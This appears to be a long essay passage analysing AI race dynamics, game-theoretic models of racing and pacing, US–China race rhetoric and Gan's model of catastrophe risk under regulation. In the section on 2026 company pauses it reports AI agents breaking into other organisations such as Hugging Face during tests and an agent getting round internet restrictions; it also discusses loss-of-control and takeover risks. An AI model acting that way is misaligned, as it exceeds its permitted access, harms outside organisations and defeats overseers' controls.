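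The model leaves governments several ways to reduce the danger, although it is often used to support pessimism about races. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between groups, encouraging them to merge, and steering research towards methods that offer little reward for taking risks. Halving the enmity between two fully informed teams lowers the danger from 67% to 42%. To conclude that governments are helpless, one would also have to assume that they can't change any of the model's numbers, or that some of the teams can't be regulated.

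### When racing is bad for the racers

In that model, everyone would be better off if everyone were careful, but this isn't always true in the model presented in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Its simulated developers either follow safety rules or ignore them and move faster, and they tend to copy whoever is doing better. A developer that ignores the rules may suffer a setback and lose everything it has gained.

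If the race is short and unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, the outcome depends on the probability of a setback:

- Below 33%, the developers are better off if they all take the risk, and they do.
- Between 33% and 78%, they would be better off if they were all safe, but unsafe development spreads anyway.
- Above 78%, safe development spreads without any regulation.

At the first threshold, the speed and the risk cancel out, because 1.5 times the speed multiplied by a two-thirds chance of keeping the gains equals 1. The second threshold is much higher because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one. Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps between the two thresholds and is useless or harmful outside that range.

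They mean the developers' own welfare, though. They report that their results also hold when the setback hits the other racers, but a government would also care about people outside the race, so it might reasonably want a rule at a risk of 10%.

### An experiment with paid players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, ran a similar race with real people. They recruited participants online, paired them, and asked each to play a company in a technological race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

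The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Choosing Unsafe also earned more points in each round. Each player got 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player got 0.6.

A player who won or tied could still suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. In the 90% group, a player who won after choosing Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

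Over nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would expect 59 points each. If they always chose Unsafe, they would expect about 61 points each in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. So in the two riskier groups, players had a strong shared interest in playing Safe. But each was also tempted to cheat a little, because a single Unsafe choice in nine rounds was enough to win the whole prize against a rival who always played Safe. Doing so carried only a 10% chance of a setback, even in the riskiest group.

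The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 players in 172 pairs. Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in each of the 60% and 90% groups. Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found almost no difference (0.03 standard deviations). The 10% group, which they added later, differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation, which was barely statistically significant. Players' general willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices.

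The rival's previous choice was a better predictor. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round (a coefficient of 0.64 on the log-odds). Players who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it later, though this link was weaker.

The title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe choices has less support. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result was barely significant, and only when the analysis accounted for first-round choices. In a simpler analysis without interaction terms, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

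Even the finding about copying needs some caution. The researchers looked for it after their original predictions had failed. In another analysis, which allowed for lasting differences between pairs, a rival's Unsafe choice raised the odds that a player would also choose Unsafe by only about a third, and the effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much risk people would have taken without one.

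Such a game shows that people will keep taking large risks with their own earnings in a race, and that they may focus more on a rival than on the size of the risk. I would be wary of inferring much about Washington and Beijing from it. A president might have the same impulse, but also has advisers, months to think, and ways of negotiating with the other side. The players could see how safely their rival had been playing, but they had no way to make a deal. Each player also risked only their own earnings, whereas a state that loses control of AI would endanger its rival too.

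The copying also worked in favor of safety, since players were more likely to play Safe after their rival had done so. If leaders behave the same way, a government that shows restraint first might get some in return, in which case it would matter who governs.

### What the companies did in 2026

AI companies have much more at stake than the players did, and their record is mixed. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it dropped the pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company that publicly worries about the dangers of AI made its restraint depend on its rivals, which is almost exactly what the pessimists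 would predict.

Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work that summer. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and OpenAI then paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks, as Axios reported. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into other organisations during tests, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after another agent got round its internet restrictions. According to Reuters, it also shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

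So a company can stop despite competition. But these pauses came after the companies' own models had misbehaved, when carrying on could have brought lawsuits, more break-ins or a harsher government response. We can't infer from them whether a company would stop because of a danger that nobody has seen yet. The two summer pauses also lasted only weeks, and a company would lose far more from a slowdown long enough for safety research to catch up.

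In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk among those who soon supported him. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had already signed a statement asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for such a slowdown.

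Amodei proposed independent evaluators inside the companies, coordination across the industry, and cooperation between countries. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed on its own only to the evaluators, the step that slows it down the least, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

If the executives mean what they say, they agree with only part of the pessimists' argument. They think one company can't slow down much by itself, but they don't think governments are powerless, since part of what they want is for governments to help everyone slow down together. Some critics warn that government intervention would mainly protect the companies already ahead.

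### When shared danger slows a race

Fudenberg and Koh take up Amodei's proposal and ask when two selfish firms would slow down without any government. In their game, each firm can change its speed at any time, from a complete pause to racing as fast as possible. Safety research advances at its own steady rate, which is slower than the firms' top speed. A disaster can happen only once the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle. From then on it can happen at any moment, and it would end both firms' profits for good.

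The danger depends only on the more advanced firm, so that firm can make both safe by holding back. It loses some or all of its lead while the other catches up. After that, both can move forward together at the speed of safety research, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. The leader holds back to protect its own future profits.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how great the danger is compared with the profits from racing. Take the simplest case, in which the danger is the same however far the leader has crossed the line. Suppose that one more unit of capability multiplies a firm's own profits by about 7.4 and divides its rival's by about 2.7, and that safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. (These are α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5 in the paper's notation, and the thresholds below are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.) Then there are three cases:

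- If disasters arrive at a rate below 0.5 per unit of time, permanent racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Racing adds more to both firms' profits than the danger takes away.
- If the rate is between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Either can last if each firm expects it of the other.
- If the rate is above 1, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium. Even against a rival that never slows down, a firm that is ahead does better by staying at the safety line for a while.

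In the middle case, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, where the danger grows with the distance past the line, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races too. So a leader that expects its rival to race will also race, even though both firms would prefer that they both slow down. A government could make a large difference here just by persuading each firm that the other would slow down, because neither would then have a reason to race.

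This counters the strong claim that competition always forces actors to race, but firms in the model would still accept a lot of danger before slowing down. In the example with constant danger, they would rather race whenever the danger rate is below 0.5. A rate of 0.5 means a 39% chance of disaster in the time it would take two firms racing side by side to multiply their profits by 2.7. The numbers are only illustrative, but the firms count only their own lost profits, and the public would surely want them to slow down much earlier. That leaves a wide range of danger in which a government would have to step in.

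Shared danger also discourages racing most effectively early on. If capabilities are already far beyond the safety line, waiting for safety research to catch up may take so long and require giving up so much that the leader races forever. The game also assumes that both firms know how great the danger is. A company or state that thought the danger was small would race even if it was large, so it matters how well governments understand the problem and whether they can convince others.

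A government could also speed up safety research. If that research advanced at three quarters of the firms' top speed instead of half, the two thresholds would fall to 0.25 and 0.5, so firms would start pacing at a much lower level of danger. But if the danger grows in proportion to how far the leader has crossed the line, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research almost keeps up with the firms.

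All of this depends on firms seeing what their rivals are doing, but AI companies often use models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. A firm can then pretend to pace while racing in secret. By the time its rival notices and starts racing too, the firm has a lead the rival can't close.

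With the same numbers, a disaster rate of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3 (also from the paper), pacing is worth 0.4 to each firm. A firm that cheats and is found out at once gets only about 0.34. But it gains more the longer it can hide, and by Fudenberg and Koh's formula, cheating beats pacing once the delay exceeds about 0.6 units of time. If the danger is above the upper threshold, pacing can survive any delay. But racing is also possible at any level of danger, though they use a less demanding definition of equilibrium for this part.

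They suggest that outside evaluators, such as the AI-testing non-profit METR, could solve much of the problem by reporting on models before their release. The one step that Anthropic was willing to take alone therefore looks more valuable than it first seems, because it could make the other steps easier. A government could go further and require every company to give evaluators access.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, information about rivals makes the race more dangerous. The results differ because Armstrong's teams make one choice and then wait for the outcome, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and respond. AI companies release new models every few months and react to each other, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to how they compete now. Armstrong's might fit better if the race came down to one last training run, because a firm that learned its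 rival was close behind could drop its precautions and finish before anyone could respond.

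## The case that governments create the race or make it worse

Models of racing depend on assumed values, such as how much each team minds losing and how much the winner gets. Governments can change these values, though people who think governments are helpless usually treat them as fixed. Some writers think governments mostly change them for the worse. A president who says the country must beat China makes losing seem worse, which raises what Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman call enmity. A defence ministry that buys AI makes the prize bigger, and a government that blocks chip sales to a rival gives that rival a reason to make its own.

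American governments have done all of this. In 2021 a federal commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from roughly $800 million that year to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. The Biden administration restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. President Trump's AI Action Plan of 2025 opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI.

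According to Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), Chinese policymakers now have an incentive to build a chip supply chain that depends on nobody else. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which Washington tries harder to hold back Chinese AI and Beijing seeks leverage in response, possibly over Taiwan.

Talk of a race can also weaken the position of cautious people in the rival country. Transformer reports that an American researcher was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out, and that a Chinese participant complained that its first line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is only one conversation, but an official in Beijing who wants to slow down has to explain why China should do so just after its rival has announced a race.

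Some of the rivalry would exist whatever the US government said. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American security think tank, thinks the competition comes from the different preferences of the United States and China for how to organise the world. American fears of losing a race also began when China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030. So the claim that governments make the race worse is easier to defend than the claim that they created it.

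### China as a lobbying argument

Companies have encouraged governments to think this way. "When the Chips Are Down", a 2026 preprint by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how the technology industry has invoked the race with China in newspaper advertisements, policy papers and congressional hearings. The Transformer article is by one of the four and draws on their research.

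In one of the earliest examples in Transformer's account, from 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars from the government to compete with it. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese companies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes his prepared talking points, which included the same argument against breaking up Facebook.

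In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a state bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

Companies have also used the same threat to argue for opposite policies, and each company's view of how to win suited its own business. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic saying that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, whose company AMD makes such chips, agreed that the most advanced ones should stay under export controls but saw an opportunity in spreading American technology worldwide. Nvidia, which sells more of these chips than AMD, called the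 controls misguided.

People have even cited China as a reason not to regulate, both on the grounds that it has too few rules and on the grounds that it has too many. Schmidt said in 2021 that China was "not busy stopping things because of regulation". But a speaker at one of the congressional hearings analysed in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) warned against adopting China's regulations.

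There is some evidence that appeals to competition with China sway policymakers. The investor Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers who start out in favour of regulating AI change their minds when he brings up China, according to Responsible Statecraft. In May 2026 President Trump called off the signing of an order on AI a few hours before the ceremony. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said, adding that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*). He signed an order 12 days later, so the argument delayed the policy but did not stop it.

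Andreessen and the other lobbyists may believe what they tell policymakers, and Transformer accepts that some advocates do. Officials also had their own reasons to worry about China, so we can't infer from examples of companies using the argument how different policy would have been if companies hadn't used it. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded two of the think tanks that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. The article criticises that thinking, so the shared funder doesn't obviously bias it towards its conclusion.

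By September 2026, the argument for racing no longer depended on the leading AI companies. The heads of several of them asked for a coordinated slowdown, and Trump refused. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he saw leadership in AI as central to competition with China, and Rendall and colleagues quote him as writing, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" After telling Washington about the race for years, the companies could not easily persuade it to stop racing.

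### Whether there is anything to win

Trump's slogan assumes that coming first matters a great deal. Scott Alexander disputes this in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. He argues that the electricity race made Edison rich but didn't change the balance of power between countries, and that every developed country now has electricity. He says the same of cars and computers.

Alexander thinks AI is usually more like the stealth bomber than nuclear weapons, since a country two years behind has worse AI rather than none. A country either had nuclear weapons or didn't, but when America invented stealth bombers, its rivals merely had slightly worse planes.

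Alexander allows two exceptions. The first is that if somebody worked out how to make powerful AI safe, it would be good for them to build it before anyone careless did. The second is a fast takeoff, in which AI improves itself so quickly that a six-month lead becomes an overwhelming advantage. But in a takeoff that fast, nobody would have time to check one version before the next appeared, so he thinks the winner would almost certainly lose control of its AI.

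It is inconsistent to say that AI is just another technology, so safety isn't worth a delay, and also that losing the race would be a disaster. A country can catch up later in an ordinary technology, and if AI isn't ordinary, safety matters more than anything else.

The argument leaves out some cases in between. A country might use a temporary lead to break into a rival's computer networks, even without a takeoff. Alexander concedes that AI might tip the balance of a badly timed war. He also wrote before GPT-5, and doubted that AI would soon improve itself, because computing power was often the limit. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of self-improvement may already be visible in the amount of AI engineering that coding agents now do. That makes his second exception more likely, but it strengthens the case for caution at least as much as the case for hurrying.

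It is also unclear whether China is running the race that US officials fear. Its main national AI strategy doesn't mention AGI and focuses on spreading AI through industry, and the government hasn't gathered the country's computing power in one place, which a state project to build AGI would need. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told a congressional committee that China was running "several different AI races", in areas such as making models more efficient. Rendall and colleagues still thought in October 2026 that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence.

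But a government's secret plans may differ from its published ones. An expert in Beijing told Transformer that betting everything on computing power wouldn't make sense for Chinese companies while they have fewer advanced chips and less money. If so, they might race harder once they have more of both. In the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*, Representative John Moolenaar says China is so desperate for American-designed chips because AI is already changing how countries fight wars.

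A government that misjudges competition from China can do a lot of damage at home. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies. A government can stop such a race with a rule that applies to all of them. In the earlier example with a foreign company, the rule was still worth having if that company's early release did little harm to domestic companies. Officials who overestimate this harm may reject a rule that would have left their own companies better off.

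### A Manhattan Project for AI

The most ambitious way to race is a state-run crash programme. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for one in his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness". He thought AI companies guarded their models and methods so badly that China could steal them, and that a government could protect them like military secrets. He also argued that a comfortable lead would give a country time to stop and check its systems, which it wouldn't have with a rival close behind. And if somebody is going to control technology this powerful, an elected government with courts and a legislature seemed to him a better choice than a company's chief executive or the Chinese Communist Party.

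Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue against such a project. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants an international halt to the most dangerous AI development. They compare four ways the world could handle AI and rate the risks of each:

| Approach | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
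| International ability to halt AI, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, much as now | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Compared with light regulation, the national project reduces the risk of misuse, because fewer people can get hold of dangerous models. It increases the risks of war and of a lasting bad regime. The risk of losing control stays high, because the project would still be rushing to build systems that nobody knows how to control. These ratings are only judgments, and the categories are so broad that a project could cut the chance of losing control from 60% to 40% and the risk would still be rated high.

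Barnett and Scher also list seven ways the project could fail:

- China overtakes the United States.
- Dangerous capabilities spread to terrorists or other states.
- The project provokes sabotage or war.
- The technology or the supply of chips hits a limit.
- The project loses control of its AI.
- It succeeds technically but gains no decisive advantage.
- Somebody uses the AI to seize power, or the government can't agree on how to use it.

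If the project had an independent 90% chance of avoiding each of the seven, it would have a 48% chance of avoiding them all (0.9 to the seventh power). This calculation is a little unfair to Aschenbrenner, since hitting a technical limit might harm nobody, and an international halt would also need many things to go right.

A bigger problem with his argument is that the project could change how the rival behaves. In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model where everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team sets its safety equal to its lead divided by its enmity. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5, so safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If a national project increases the lead to 0.3 but doubles the enmity to 1, safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. When enmity doubles, the project lowers the risk only if it more than doubles the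 lead.

In a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz cites a related argument by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman. Supporters of racing assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. But if both assumptions are true, the country that is behind has a strong reason to attack before the other finishes. Mateusz adds that even a large advantage may not let a country impose its will on others. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still failed to get the governments it wanted.

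Aschenbrenner's argument about security is his strongest, because it doesn't require a race. A government could make companies protect their models without trying to build superintelligence, and Barnett and Scher say the same protections would make a halt easier to enforce. They also concede that a national project would leave fewer developers to stop if the government changed its mind. But the argument for putting a democratic state in charge depends on whether anyone could hold that state to account.

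### When state capacity adds danger

A more capable government can also do more harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that intervening lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points when a government acts well and raises it by 10 when it acts badly. A government that acts well 70% of the time lowers the risk by 4 points on average, while one that acts well only 40% of the time raises it by 2. Doubling the government's capacity doubles both averages, to a fall of 8 points and a rise of 4. Better accountability can help by making bad decisions rarer or letting courts and voters reverse them sooner.

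The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes this danger in the American government's control over new models. Trump's order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review and explicitly did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later the administration restricted two of Anthropic's models, after which other companies could hardly treat its requests as voluntary. The administration finalised the rules for the review in August but reportedly declined to publish them.

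The think tank worries that a president could secretly give his own party early access to a powerful model before an election, or hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor his family had invested in. It doesn't claim that either has happened. It admits that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to let presidents restrict models temporarily, but with disclosure and court review.

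*AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, a critique in the legal publication Just Security, suggests that the companies may not mind this arrangement. The order lets the government and developers choose "trusted partners" who get new models early, but it never defines the term. Leading companies could therefore help write the rules and use them to keep smaller rivals out, while the White House could gain power over the whole market.

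Having fewer competitors might make the race less dangerous, since extra teams usually add danger in Armstrong's model, but it would also concentrate power. A company that depends on officials' favour might also be less willing to tell them when its models misbehave.

The administration's own explanation was more modest. In the order, it promised to avoid burdensome "top-down" regulation and to work "hand-in-hand with American industry" to balance innovation with national security. Officials and banks worried about how well new models could find weaknesses in software. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026) reports that agencies wanted time before a model's release to look for threats to banks and utilities.

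That is a good reason for the government to see models early. It also justifies some secrecy, since publishing the details of a hacking test could help attackers. But the government could publish who makes the decisions, on what grounds, and how a company can appeal, without helping them.

### Why the effect of government can look like an effect of competition

If governments add to competitive pressure, a better one could reduce risk mainly by easing that pressure, and it might get no credit for that. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% under one president and 14% under another, who reassures China and persuades companies to test for longer. Someone who compared the two presidents at the same level of competitive pressure would find no difference between them and would attribute the whole 6-point difference to competition, even though the second president was the one who reduced the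 pressure.

A fairer comparison would count the pressure each president adds or removes as that president's effect, and count as competition only the pressure that any likely leader would face. That pressure is still large, because companies would want to make money under any president, and China announced its AI ambitions before either Biden or Trump had much of an AI policy.

Biden and Trump also differed less on this than their policies suggest. Biden's officials told Axios in private that they calculated every move to keep China from winning on AI, and Trump says much the same in public. The American government may well have made the race worse under both, but choosing between them would have made much less difference than choosing a president who didn't believe in the race.

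## Whether one country's rules can slow its own companies

A president who didn't believe in a race with China would still govern a country whose AI companies were racing each other. The earlier example of a common rule for two such companies used invented numbers. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate what such a rule might achieve for three leading companies in one country. In his main scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 75% if the companies race and 6% under a common rule.

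If this is even roughly true, a government able to impose the rule would matter enormously. But this is a working paper from November 2026, and its results depend heavily on the assumptions that Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built into the model.

### How the model works

The model covers a "takeoff" period, which starts when AI can do all the engineering work of building AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power between serving customers, making its AI more capable, and making it safer. Safety always gets 5%. The company chooses the share for capability research and keeps it fixed for the whole period.

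Four things then change over time:

- Computing power doubles every six months, whatever the company decides.
- Capability grows faster when research gets more computing power, but quadrupling the computing power only doubles the speed. Better models also help with research, so the same computing power achieves ten times as much at the end as at the start.
- Safety knowledge builds up. A year of safety research cuts the danger of every later model to about 36% of what it would otherwise have been.
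- The hazard, meaning the chance per month of a catastrophe if none has happened yet, rises with the capability of the current model and with the speed at which the company is training a stronger one. Safety knowledge lowers it.

The cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of the hazard over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For example, a cumulative hazard of 1.39 means a 75% probability of catastrophe.

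At full speed, a company spends half its computing power on capability research and finishes in 18 months. Three quarters of the danger comes in roughly the last three months, when the models are strongest and improve fastest. A slower company knows more about safety when it reaches that stage, but it also spends longer with each dangerous model. With Gan's numbers, the extra knowledge usually outweighs the extra exposure.

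Companies hurry to win a prize for commercial leadership. If there is no catastrophe, every company keeps its business, and one also wins the prize, which is worth three times as much as the business. Finishing a year before a rival multiplies a company's odds against that rival by 2.5, so a company a year ahead of two rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three finish together. A catastrophe at any company destroys the business of all three.

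### When a company accepts another month of delay

Gan defines the "value of a month" as the reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. A company accepts the extra month if this value is above a hurdle that depends on who else is delaying.

Under a common rule, all three companies delay together. Their chances of winning the prize don't change, so the only cost of a month's delay is receiving the profits a month later. Gan sets that cost at 0.25% a month, or 3% a year. The companies as a group would therefore accept any month of delay worth at least that much.

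A company that delays alone has a much worse expected payoff. Suppose each company's business is worth 1 and the prize is worth 3. If each company has a one in three chance of winning the prize, it can expect to get 2 if there is no catastrophe.

1. Falling a month behind lowers the company's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points. That costs it 0.05, or 2.5% of the 2 it was expecting.
2. Waiting costs another 0.25%, so the month costs 2.75% altogether.
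3. The delay only makes the company's own models safer, and they account for a third of the danger. To make up for a cost of 2.75%, the month has to be worth three times as much, about 8.3%.

Suppose V is the value of a month, r is the loss from waiting, N is the number of companies, κ is how strongly a head start affects the odds (0.075 per month), and π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain (one half). The delay is worthwhile under a common rule if V ≥ r, while a racing company accepts it if V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

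Gan also considers a case where a lottery decides who gets the prize, so arriving early doesn't help. A company that delays alone then loses only the 0.25% from waiting. Since it still controls only a third of the danger, its hurdle is 0.75%.

In the main scenario, each further month is worth less the slower the companies already are. They slow down until the value of a month has fallen to their hurdle, so a high hurdle means they stop slowing down early:

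| Situation | Hurdle per month | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | – | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule nearly bans capability research for almost six years. The companies finish only because their computing power grows almost 3,000-fold in that time, so that by the end even 0.06% of it is more than a racing company used for research at the start.

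This rule would also maximize the companies' combined profits. Gan leaves out the benefit to customers of getting better AI sooner and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone outside the industry. A government that cared about the public might want a faster or slower pace, depending on which it thought was larger.

The version with a 12-month limit is closer to something a government might attempt. It lowers the probability of catastrophe by 28 percentage points, about 40% of the full rule's reduction, with less than a quarter of its delay.

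### One company's restraint, and safety audits without a speed limit

If one company alone adopts the 0.06% share, its two rivals cut their research only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this drop is about a quarter of what a common rule would achieve. By Gan's formula, the careful company's chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about 1%. Milder restraint doesn't do better. If one company goes down to 10%, the probability of catastrophe falls to 68%, compared with 52% under a common rule at 10%.

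Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge by all three companies wouldn't last either, because each would gain by speeding up again. I think he is too pessimistic, because the companies in his model choose a speed once and can't react to each other. In the game that Fudenberg and Koh study, the threat that everyone will go back to racing can keep a firm slow, as long as its rivals would notice if it sped up.

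The White House accord of September 2026 calls for companies to adopt controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single way to test models. In Gan's model, an agreement like this leaves every company with the same 8.3% hurdle, so it doesn't slow the race.

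One country's rules might still make the companies more careful. Suppose audits led all three to spend 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%. Their models would be safer, so each month of delay would be worth less to them, and they would raise capability research from 50% to 75%. The probability of catastrophe would still fall from 75% to about 54%. With a common rule on speed as well, it would fall to 4%.

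Cutting the chance of a catastrophe by 21 points, to 54%, would be a huge achievement for an agreement that doesn't limit the speed of development, though Gan presents the result as disappointing. The bigger problem is that the accord doesn't require companies to spend 25%, or any other share, on safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds only limited evidence on how well voluntary safety measures work in the long run.

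### How much of the danger comes from the contest

Racing and the common rule are 69 percentage points apart. The gap exists because companies compete for the prize and because each ignores the harm its research could do to the others.

If the contest is removed first, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, so the contest seems to account for 91% of the gap. If companies must first take into account all the danger their own research adds, while still competing for the prize, the probability falls to 33%. Removing the contest after that closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, the contest's share is 65%.

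The answers differ because the effects of the two causes multiply. The prize makes a month of delay cost a company 2.5%, and ignoring two thirds of the benefit triples that to 7.5%. Removing either cause stops most of the racing, so a government might not have to deal with both.

A government could make companies pay for the risks they impose on others. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) uses a model to argue that a race to AGI stops only if companies bear the cost of ruin themselves, and calculates how much liability this would take. But a company can't pay damages after a catastrophe that has destroyed it, so the government would have to collect the money beforehand, perhaps by requiring insurance or charging a fee for risky research.

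The contest also matters less if AI is less dangerous. Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed, which a common rule lowers to about 4%, a gap of 21 points. The contest accounts for 69% of that gap if it is counted first and 20% if it is counted second, an average of 44%. So even within this one model, competition for the prize could account for most of the danger or less than half.

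### What the numbers depend on

Gan took his most important inputs from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 blog post by AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A. The post assumes an 18-month takeoff and three companies, and puts the chance of AI takeover at 75% at full speed and around 40% under good regulation. The group says it is highly uncertain and offers the numbers "for the sake of example".

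Gan treats the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause and sets the productivity of safety research to match. Gan's model therefore can't show whether delay makes AI safer, because it is based on a guess that one year of delay helps a lot, extended over almost six years. By the end of the 69 months, safety knowledge has reduced the danger of any given AI model by a factor of about 380.

Safety research might not keep producing results like that, because researchers could run out of things to learn from weak models. In that case, 6% would be far too low. In the extreme case where safety research produces no new knowledge, every month of delay only adds danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the companies down.

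Gan also assumes the racing speed. He supposes that companies put half of their computing power into capability research, then adjusts the strength of the contest until they choose to. At that speed a month is worth 8.3%. Impatience and disregard for others account for only 0.75%, so he attributes the rest to the prize.

Another possible explanation is that the people running the companies think AI is less dangerous than it is in the model. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed were 10%, a month of delay would be worth only 0.63%. That is below the 0.75% hurdle, so companies would race at least this fast even if they gained nothing by arriving early. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at between 5% and 10%. If company leaders believe something similar, making the prize smaller wouldn't slow them down much. A government would then have to convince them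 they were wrong or force them to slow down.

Changing the other inputs gives these catastrophe probabilities:

| Change to the main scenario | Racing | Common rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 6% |
| A head start matters half as much | 49% | 6% |
| A head start matters twice as much | 81% | 6% |
| Takeoff at full speed lasts 9 months | 77% | 10% |
| Takeoff at full speed lasts 36 months | 66% | 4% |
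| Safety research is 25% less productive | 89% | 7% |
| Safety research is twice as productive | 44% | 4% |

The results for racing vary a lot, while those for the common rule hardly change. That stability isn't very reassuring, because companies under a rule with no deadline can make up for almost any bad news by waiting longer. So the low numbers for the rule mostly reflect the assumption that a government could keep it in place for five years or more.

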